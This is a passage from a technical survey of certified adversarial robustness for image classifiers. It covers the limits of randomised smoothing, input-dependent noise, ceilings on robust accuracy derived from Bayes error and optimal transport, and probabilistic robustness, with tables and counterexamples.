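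Cohen and colleagues rely on this redundancy when they argue that larger images tolerate more noise, which would keep the l∞ radius constant as resolution rises. This benefit has not fully appeared on real data sets. An l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to the same l∞ radius as 3.5 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at 0.5, but only 12% of ImageNet images even at 3.0. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

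*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result that limits the l2 radius to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. The length of Gaussian noise is about σ√d, so for a fixed σ the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. The paper nevertheless concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows.

### Using more than the vote shares

The impossibility results assume that the certificate uses only vote shares and that the noise has the same distribution around every input. Yang and colleagues point out that dropping either assumption could avoid the limit. One algorithm enlarges the radius by computing many more statistics of the base classifier, but takes about 100 times as long. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* also gathers more information, by querying the classifier under several noise distributions. Another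 scheme shows the classifier a random subset of the pixels instead of adding noise. It certifies against changes to a limited number of pixels, but Yang and colleagues knew of no comparable scheme for l∞.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces the dimension by smoothing in a low-dimensional space that keeps the statistically important features of the data. Changes at right angles to this space cannot affect the prediction, so the certified region extends without limit in those directions. The projection helps only if the classifier does not need the discarded features to identify the class.

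### Shrinking decision regions

Stronger noise also distorts the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier returns class B inside a disc of radius 1 in the plane and class A everywhere else. Because the disc's edge curves inward, more than half of the noisy copies of a point near it land outside the disc, so the smoothed classifier returns B only on a smaller disc. At the centre, B's share of the vote is 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)).

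| σ | B's share at the centre | Radius of B's smoothed region | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 59% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 39% | None | None |

Class B disappears once σ exceeds 0.85. The certified radius at the centre falls throughout the table, even though the formula for the radius has σ as a factor.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that every bounded region shrinks under enough noise. With c classes, a ball of radius R in d dimensions has vanished by the time σ exceeds R√(c/d). For two classes and R = 1, they found that the ball vanished at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at 0.141 in 50. Cones, which are unbounded, shrink by an amount proportional to σ but never vanish. For two classes, a region that lies inside a half-space keeps its full extent only if it is a half-space.

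The ball result also applies to images with values between 0 and 1, which all lie in a ball of radius √d/2. In a two-class vote, a class region confined to that ball would vanish under smoothing with σ above 0.71. Networks trained with noise still produce certificates at σ = 1, so their class regions must extend well beyond the real images.

The distortion affects some classes much more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with the same noise level.

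| σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Average radius, correct predictions only | Average radius, errors counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Cats were the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1. Networks trained on clean images did far worse. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy, while one class had 98%. Noisy training helps because it expands compact classes before smoothing shrinks them, but the two effects don't cancel exactly. At σ = 1, using ten noisy copies per training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 22% to 28%, but using 50 reduced it to 3%. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the disparity a serious fairness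 issue that must be solved before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

### Choosing the noise for each input

The certificate compares votes at x and at its neighbours under the same kernel, so it does not directly allow a separate σ for each input. Choosing σ this way would be useful because inputs tolerate different amounts of noise. Suppose a base classifier on a line returns B within 0.5 of zero and A elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 0.25, class B has 95% of the vote and a certified radius of 0.42. If σ is 1 at x = 0.1, B's share there is only 38%, so the prediction changes well inside the certified radius.

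Allowing only gradual changes in σ doesn't help much in high dimensions. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and about 28.8 at σ = 0.52. Each length varies by only about 0.4, so a classifier could identify the kernel from the length alone about 94% of the time. The worst-case classifier in the proof can exploit this. Sun, Mao and Vechev report that *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* therefore permits very little variation in σ.

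Some earlier fixes divide the input space into regions, each with a constant σ, and store these regions as queries arrive. The prediction for an input then depends on which inputs came before it, and the system cannot process queries in parallel. Another method tries several fixed noise levels and uses the largest one that yields a certificate, but this level is often higher than the best choice.

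Dual randomised smoothing, the 2025 method of Sun, Mao and Vechev, smooths both the choice of σ and the classification. The 2024 paper on the curse of dimensionality uses the same name for a different method. One smoothed classifier selects σ from a short list, and a second classifies the image with the selected noise. If the choice of σ is constant within a radius R_σ, and the class is constant within R_c for that σ, then the final prediction is constant within the smaller of the two radii. Every input in that ball uses the same σ, so the ordinary certificate applies. Each classifier's certificate receives half of the allowed failure probability.

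For example, suppose the selector uses noise with σ = 1 and chooses σ = 0.5 with 95% of its vote, which gives R_σ = 1.64. If the second classifier then gives cat 90% of the vote, R_c is 0.64, and so is the final radius. If the selector's vote were only 60%, R_σ would be 0.25, and so would the final radius. To train the selector, Sun, Mao and Vechev use 100 noisy copies of each training image to estimate its certified radius at every σ on the list, then label the image with the σ that gives the largest radius.

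The selector adds about 60% to the computation. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. On ImageNet, the reported gains were 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5.

Adaptive randomised smoothing, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for l∞ changes, splits a fixed noise budget between two stages. The result of the first noisy stage can influence how the second processes the input. Two independent noisy copies with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ reveal as much about the input as one copy with standard deviation σ, where

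1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Splitting a budget of σ = 0.5 equally therefore requires σ = 0.71 in each stage. The first stage has to provide enough information to compensate for the extra noise in the second. According to Sun, Mao and Vechev, the fixed budget limits how far the method can adapt to each input, and the approach does not extend to l2.

### Discarding infeasible copies

Some systems discard noisy copies that are infeasible inputs or that the network classifies with low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. The ordinary proof limits how fast a class's share of all noisy copies can change as the input moves. That limit does not apply to a class's share of the retained copies, because the number of retained copies also changes as the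 input moves.

In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the system labels noisy copies below −1 as A and those above 1 as B, and discards the rest. At x = −0.1, class A has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away. If the total includes discarded copies, A's share is 18.4% and B's is 13.6%, and the same formula gives exactly 0.1.

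If the retained set is convex, the usual formula still holds for the retained votes. The set of images with every pixel value between 0 and 1 is a cube, which is convex, so a system can safely discard noisy copies outside that range. The set retained by a confidence filter is usually not convex. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, keeping only copies classified with more than 90% confidence. The table shows the results at an l2 radius of 0.5.

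| Method | Images reported as correct and certified |
|---|---|
| Usual formula applied to retained votes (invalid) | 60.07% |
| Valid certificate for the same filtered classifier | 32.02% |
| Ordinary smoothing without a filter | 39.17% |

They also searched for prediction changes inside the invalid radii of 128 images and confirmed them for 12. In a separate test, they used the geometry of a different filter to derive a stronger certificate. It covered 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the general method, but ordinary smoothing without a filter covered 948.

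## Whether overlapping classes cap robust accuracy

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stayed far below ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Sun report that at an l∞ radius of 2/255 it rose from 53.89% in 2017 to only 62.84% in 2023. They attribute part of the shortfall to the data. If inputs from two classes lie close together, a robust classifier has to give them the same label, and some of those labels will be wrong regardless of the network or training method.

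### The argument from the Bayes error

The argument for a cap is that robust training gives each example's label to the points in its vicinity, so it fits D * v, the data distribution D convolved with the vicinity function v, instead of D. Convolution cannot lower the Bayes error, so by this argument robust accuracy has a ceiling that depends only on the data and the vicinity.

The proof of the middle step is short. Let p_k be the joint density of class k. The Bayes classifier picks the class with the largest density at each input, so its accuracy on D is ∫ max_k p_k(x) dx. No single p_j exceeds max_k p_k anywhere, so no p_j * v exceeds (max_k p_k) * v. Therefore

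∫ max_k (p_k * v)(x) dx ≤ ∫ ((max_k p_k) * v)(x) dx = ∫ max_k p_k(x) dx.

The left-hand side is the best possible accuracy on D * v. The equality on the right holds because convolution redistributes density without changing the total.

Zhang and Sun measured the increase on two artificial two-class problems in the plane. Moons consists of two interlocking crescents with Gaussian noise, and Chan has class densities that change more sharply near the centre. The vicinity was a square of half-width 0.15.

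| Data set | Bayes error of D | Bayes error of D * v |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 8.54% | 9.24% |
| Chan | 5.39% | 9.66% |

The error increases slightly for Moons but nearly doubles for Chan. Near the centre of Chan, convolution reverses which class is more probable, as it did for the narrow strip of class B in an earlier example.

### What the inequality proves

As shown earlier, a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on D * v, which cannot exceed 1 minus the Bayes error of D * v. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 90.76% on Moons and 90.34% on Chan for any classifier.

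These ceilings can be far above the certified accuracy that a network reaches. Zhang and Sun used certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Their network had a certified accuracy of 84.24% on Moons but only 32.35% on Chan. The ceiling on Chan is 90.34%, which is too high to explain that result.

The first step of the argument is stronger than this inequality and is false in general, because the classifier with the highest accuracy on D * v need not have the highest robust accuracy. Suppose class A has probability 0.4, all at 0, class B has probability 0.3 at −1.5 and 0.3 at 1.5, and the radius ε is 1. Convolution with a box gives A density 0.2 from −1 to 1, and B density 0.15 from −2.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2.5. The Bayes classifier of D * v therefore returns A from −1 to 1 and B outside.

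This classifier has an accuracy of 85% on D * v but a robust accuracy of only 40%. It misclassifies a quarter of each B example's vicinity, which reduces its accuracy on D * v by only a quarter of B's probability but makes both B groups non-robust. A classifier that always returns B has an accuracy of only 60% on D * v, but its robust accuracy is also 60%. No classifier can have a higher robust accuracy, because the vicinity of A overlaps those of both B groups. Training that maximised accuracy on D * v would therefore select the less robust of the two classifiers.

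With box kernels, the Bayes error of D * v does not always grow with the vicinity, although Zhang and Sun state that it does. Suppose examples of two classes alternate at the whole numbers along a very long line. A box of half-width 1 covers one example of each class, so the Bayes error is 50%. A box of half-width 1.5 covers two examples of one class and one of the other, so the Bayes error falls to 33%. The best robust accuracy, in contrast, never rises with the radius, so a ceiling computed at a small radius is valid at every larger one.

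### The tighter formula

The ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 comes from a different formula, which is meant to be tighter. It starts from D * v and assigns all the density at each point to the most probable class there. It then convolves the result with v a second time. Let K be the set of points where this second convolution mixes classes, which is roughly everything within ε of a decision boundary. With q for the density of inputs in D * v, the claimed minimum robust error is

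ζ = ∫_K q(x) dx + ∫_{outside K} (1 − max_k q(k | x)) q(x) dx.

The first term counts every input near a boundary as an error, and the second adds the Bayes error elsewhere. The claimed upper bound on robust accuracy is 1 − ζ.

A problem with two point masses shows that the formula is wrong. Half of the probability is at 0 with class A, half is at 2.5 with class B, and ε is 1. The vicinities run from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5, so a threshold at 1.25 classifies every point in both correctly and has a robust accuracy of 100%. In the formula, the first convolution gives each class a density of 0.25 over its vicinity. The second convolution widens A's range to −2 to 2 and B's to 0.5 to 4.5, so K runs from 0.5 to 2. K contains a quarter of the probability of D * v, which makes ζ 25% and the claimed ceiling 75%.

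The error comes from using the vicinity twice. Robustness requires the neighbours of the original examples to be classified correctly, but the formula also requires this of the neighbours' own neighbours. With two point masses, the formula gives no loss only if they are at least 4ε apart, although any distance above 2ε is enough.

The table compares both ceilings with the best possible robust accuracy. The third problem has two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1.

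| Problem | 1 minus the Bayes error of D * v | Tighter formula | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0, B at ±1.5, ε = 1 | 85% | 15% | 60% |
| A at 0, B at 2.5, ε = 1 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Two Gaussians, ε = 0.5 | 83.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

The simple ceiling is never below the best possible value. The tighter formula is too low in all three problems and can be too low by 45 percentage points, so it does not provide a ceiling. It may still be a reasonable approximation for smooth classes with a single boundary, since it is only 0.7 points too low for the Gaussians. Moons resembles this case, and the formula gives 85.72% there, while the trained network reached 84.24%.

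### The exact limit

An adversarial Bayes classifier has the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. For two classes, A and B, this accuracy can be computed exactly. An example from A conflicts with an example from B if they lie within 2ε of each other, because their midpoint belongs to both vicinities and can have only one label. The computation pairs as much probability as possible from A with conflicting probability from B. A classifier must fail on at least one member of every pair, so its robust error is at least the amount of probability from A that is paired.

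Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved in 2019 that, for two equally common classes, this lower bound equals the minimum robust error. Their proof uses optimal transport to find the way of moving one class's distribution onto the other's that moves the least probability farther than 2ε. Pydi and Jog derived a similar result and later extended it to classes of unequal size.

The pairing gives the right answer in all three problems above. At ε = 1, point masses at 0 and 2.5 do not conflict, so the minimum error is zero. With A at 0 and B at ±1.5, all of A's probability of 0.4 can be paired with B, so the minimum error is 40%. For the two Gaussians, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that a linear classifier is optimal. With a threshold at zero, a point from the right-hand class is robustly correct only if it lies above 0.5, which has probability Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

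The exact theory also explains why convolution with a box gives a valid but loose ceiling. If each example moves by at most ε and keeps its label, the best accuracy on the resulting distribution is a ceiling on robust accuracy. Convolution with a box spreads each example evenly over its vicinity, but an attacker can choose a more damaging displacement. In the problem with three groups, the attacker can send half of A to −0.75 and half to 0.75, and move each group of B to the point on its own side. Each point then has probability 0.2 of class A and 0.3 of class B, so no classifier can exceed 60% robust accuracy. Pydi and Jog showed that, under suitable conditions, the most damaging displacement gives the exact limit.

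The optimal classifier need not be unique. For the point masses at 0 and 2.5, every threshold between 1 and 1.5 is equally good. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved in 2021 that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists under general conditions. Frank later defined when two adversarial Bayes classifiers count as the same, and gave a procedure for finding all of them in a family of one-dimensional problems.

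With more than two classes, comparing classes in pairs no longer gives the exact limit on robust accuracy. Suppose three equally common classes have point masses so close together that all three vicinities overlap. A classifier can be robust on only one class, so the minimum robust error is two thirds, but the pairwise comparison proves only that it is at least one half.

For images, the main obstacle is that the distribution is unknown. Treating a finite sample as the distribution tends to make the limit on robust accuracy too high, because few sampled images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, even if the full distribution contains many such pairs. Zhang and Sun note in their appendix that a data set has zero Bayes error if no input appears in it with two labels. They instead estimate the CIFAR-10 densities by placing a kernel around every image. This is itself a convolution,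 so the estimate can contain overlap that the kernel created. In 3,072 dimensions, 60,000 images provide little evidence of how much of the overlap is real.

### Accuracy at 2/255

Salman and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of 68.2% on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, five years before the claim that no classifier could exceed 67.49% at that radius. They trained networks with SmoothAdv, certified l2 radii by randomised smoothing, and converted the result to l∞. On CIFAR-10, an l∞ change of 2/255 has an l2 norm of at most about 0.435, so a certificate for that l2 radius covers the whole l∞ vicinity.

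The margin is only 0.7 percentage points. The standard error from 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points, and Salman and colleagues reported the best of many models, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence against the ceiling. Some of their models also used extra training data, which Zhang and Sun require to be counted as part of the distribution. But a ceiling on all possible classifiers must hold regardless of how a classifier was trained.

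Accuracy under attack is further evidence, but not proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) evaluates seven-layer networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The networks in the table differ in how they were trained and in whether a certificate is available.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 |
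|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed classifier (Salman and colleagues) | 86.2% | Not reported | 68.2%, with high probability |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Student trained on the teacher's outputs | 88.64% | 73.62% | Not reported |
| Student trained for certification (AD-CERT) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

Melis and colleagues propose AD-CERT, a method whose loss has two parts. The first trains the student to give the teacher's clean-image probabilities on attacked images. The second uses interval bound propagation, which passes the lowest and highest possible pixel values through the network to compute a guaranteed range for every score. A separate verifier then checks each test image. The resulting certificates have no sampling error, unlike those of randomised smoothing. The highest certified accuracy in the paper's comparison at this radius was 65.08%.

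Certified accuracy may reveal little about the data. AutoAttack failed against the teacher on 72.41% of the images, yet the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds. AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy on the same data with the same architecture. The overlap between the classes did not change, so most of this difference must come from how easy each network is to verify.

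All three networks tested with AutoAttack at 2/255 scored above the proposed ceiling of 67.49%. An undiscovered attack could still lower these scores, so the certified 68.2% and the counterexample with two point masses remain stronger objections to the ceiling. Certified accuracy was far lower at 8/255, where AD-CERT reached 35.84% and the best method in the comparison, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, reached 40.39%.

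### When uncertain labels count as failures

Zhang and Sun also use a stricter definition of robustness. The usual definition requires the prediction to be correct at the original example and constant over its vicinity. Theirs also requires the classifier to match the true label of every example that could occur in the vicinity. An input that sometimes belongs to A and sometimes to B can therefore never count as robust, because one prediction cannot match both labels.

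The minimum error under this definition is at least the share of inputs with uncertain labels. With K classes, it is also at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, because the Bayes classifier is right with probability at least 1/K on every input. For two classes, the minimum is therefore at least twice the Bayes error.

Robust accuracy can differ greatly between the two definitions. If every input belongs to class A with probability 99% and to class B with probability 1%, a classifier that always returns A has a robust accuracy of 99% under the usual definition and zero under the stricter one. Zhang and Sun evaluated their trained networks under both definitions.

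| Data set | Usual definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 84.24% | Practically 0% |
| Chan | 32.35% | Practically 0% |
| FashionMNIST (images of clothing) | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.12% | 54.26% |

The result for Moons follows from the definition because the dataset's Gaussian noise gives both classes a positive density everywhere. Every label is therefore uncertain, and no classifier could score above zero. As the test set grows, it includes more of the rare examples that conflict, and the measured accuracy keeps falling. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large reductions may be a reason to rethink the robustness requirement.

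The choice of definition also affects how to interpret disagreement among human annotators. Some researchers argue that the classes in real data sets are well separated, so Bayes errors matter little. Zhang and Sun reply that annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of re-annotated CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement could rule out all of these images under the stricter definition. Under the usual definition, a dissenting label matters only in proportion to its probability, and the estimated Bayes errors of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 are only 3.1% to 5.2%.

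### Allowing a few different neighbours

In their sequel, Zhang and Sun study probabilistic robustness. A classifier meets this standard at an input if it classifies the input correctly and gives a different prediction on at most a fraction κ of the vicinity. They argue that this is often sufficient in practice, since safety standards in fields such as aviation also allow a small probability of failure. That argument suits random disturbances better than attackers, who search for the rare inputs on which the classifier fails.

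By the sequel's central theorem, an optimal classifier always returns the most common prediction in the vicinity. In randomised smoothing notation, this is the class with the largest μ_k(x). A neighbourhood vote is therefore a smoothed classifier with a box kernel.

The proof compares the vote with any other prediction at an input x. Predicting class c there succeeds with probability p(c | x) if μ_c(x) is at least 1 − κ, and never otherwise. Because κ is below one half, a prediction can succeed only if its class has more than half of the vicinity. Any class other than the most common one has at most half, so predicting it always fails. The vote is therefore at least as good as any other prediction at x.

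This argument holds the neighbours' predictions fixed, but applying the vote everywhere changes those predictions too, and therefore changes every μ_k. The proof does not, then, support the paper's claim that voting always improves probabilistic robust accuracy.

A two-dimensional example shows that voting can do harm. Half of the data lie at the origin and belong to A, and the rest lie far away and belong to B. The radius is 1, and the base classifier returns A on the square from −1 to 1 in both directions and B everywhere else. This square is exactly the vicinity of the origin, so the base classifier is robust on all the data.

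Voting replaces each prediction with the majority prediction in its own square. At a point (s, t) inside the original square, A's share of the vote is (2 − |s|)(2 − |t|)/4, which is 100% at the centre, 50% at the middle of each side and 25% at the corners. Voting therefore cuts off the corners, leaving A with 2 − 2 log 2, or 61%, of the square. At κ = 0.1, the origin is no longer robust, and probabilistic robust accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The original classifier was perfect, and hence optimal, even though it disagreed with its own neighbourhood vote near the corners, so the theorem is false as stated.

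### A smaller box

From this theorem the sequel derives a link to full robustness. For an l∞ vicinity of radius ε in n dimensions, it states that under an optimal classifier every probabilistically robust input is also fully robust within the smaller radius

r = ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

An optimal classifier can also violate this, for instance by returning the wrong class in a tiny region beside an example, which carries no penalty as long as the region fills less than κ of the vicinity. But the resulting ceiling on accuracy is correct and can be proved directly, without the voting theorem.

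Suppose a classifier returns A on at least 1 − κ of the box around x and a different class B on at least 1 − κ of the box around x′. Every point where the boxes overlap is either not A or not B. Points that are not A fill at most a fraction κ of the first box, and points that are not B fill at most κ of the second, so the overlap is at most 2κ of a box. If the l∞ distance between x and x′ is s, the overlap is also at least (1 − s/(2ε))ⁿ of a box, with equality when the inputs differ by s in every coordinate. Together, these bounds imply that s is at least 2r. Boxes of any radius below r around the two inputs therefore cannot overlap, and a new classifier can assign a single class to each such box.

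Therefore, no classifier's probabilistic robust accuracy at radius ε can exceed the best fully robust accuracy at any radius below r. The table gives r for a two-dimensional problem and for CIFAR-10 images.

| κ | n = 2 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.553ε | 0.00052ε |
| 0.01 | 0.859ε | 0.00127ε |
| 0.001 | 0.955ε | 0.00202ε |

For Moons, with ε = 0.15 and κ = 0.1, the smaller radius is 0.083, which is still substantial. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it is about a thousandth of one 8-bit brightness step. Reducing κ a hundredfold increases it only to about four thousandths of a step. In high dimensions, two boxes lose nearly all their overlap after a small diagonal shift, so even a very small tolerance removes almost all of the limit that full robustness imposes.

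This agrees with the ceilings that Zhang and Sun computed. For the image data sets, their ceiling for probabilistic robustness was close to the one for ordinary accuracy and more than 27 percentage points above the one for full robustness. But the problems with the tighter formula also affect these numbers, because the sequel applies it with the smaller box.

### Voting in practice

Zhang and Sun tested the neighbourhood vote with 100 samples per input, κ = 0.1, and radii of 0.15 for Moons and Chan, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The base networks were trained with three methods. Conditional value-at-risk training focuses on the part of each vicinity with the highest loss, and was the strongest existing method for this goal. Each entry shows probabilistic robust accuracy before and after voting.

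| Training | Moons | Chan | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 85.35% → 85.60% | 67.96% → 68.86% | 84.12% → 87.48% | 76.07% → 81.38% |
| Training for randomised smoothing | 84.76% → 85.18% | 64.67% → 66.77% | 86.29% → 88.13% | 87.98% → 88.95% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 85.52% → 85.66% | 69.46% → 70.05% | 88.50% → 91.07% | 90.63% → 90.77% |

Voting helped in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. The gains were usually smallest for networks already trained for probabilistic robustness. Voting probably helped because it removes small stray regions and leaves nearly flat boundaries in place, whereas the harmful example needed a class region no larger than the vicinity. In a test on CIFAR-10 with sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, voting with few samples sometimes lowered accuracy, and the benefit became clearer above 100 samples.

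The best CIFAR-10 network before voting was within 0.2 percentage points of the computed ceiling, which would put the ceiling at about 90.8%. Zhang and Sun take this small gap as a sign that little room for improvement remains. But several larger networks described earlier classify more than 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and random changes of at most two brightness steps should rarely alter their predictions. These networks would probably exceed the ceiling without special training, although the sequel did not test them.
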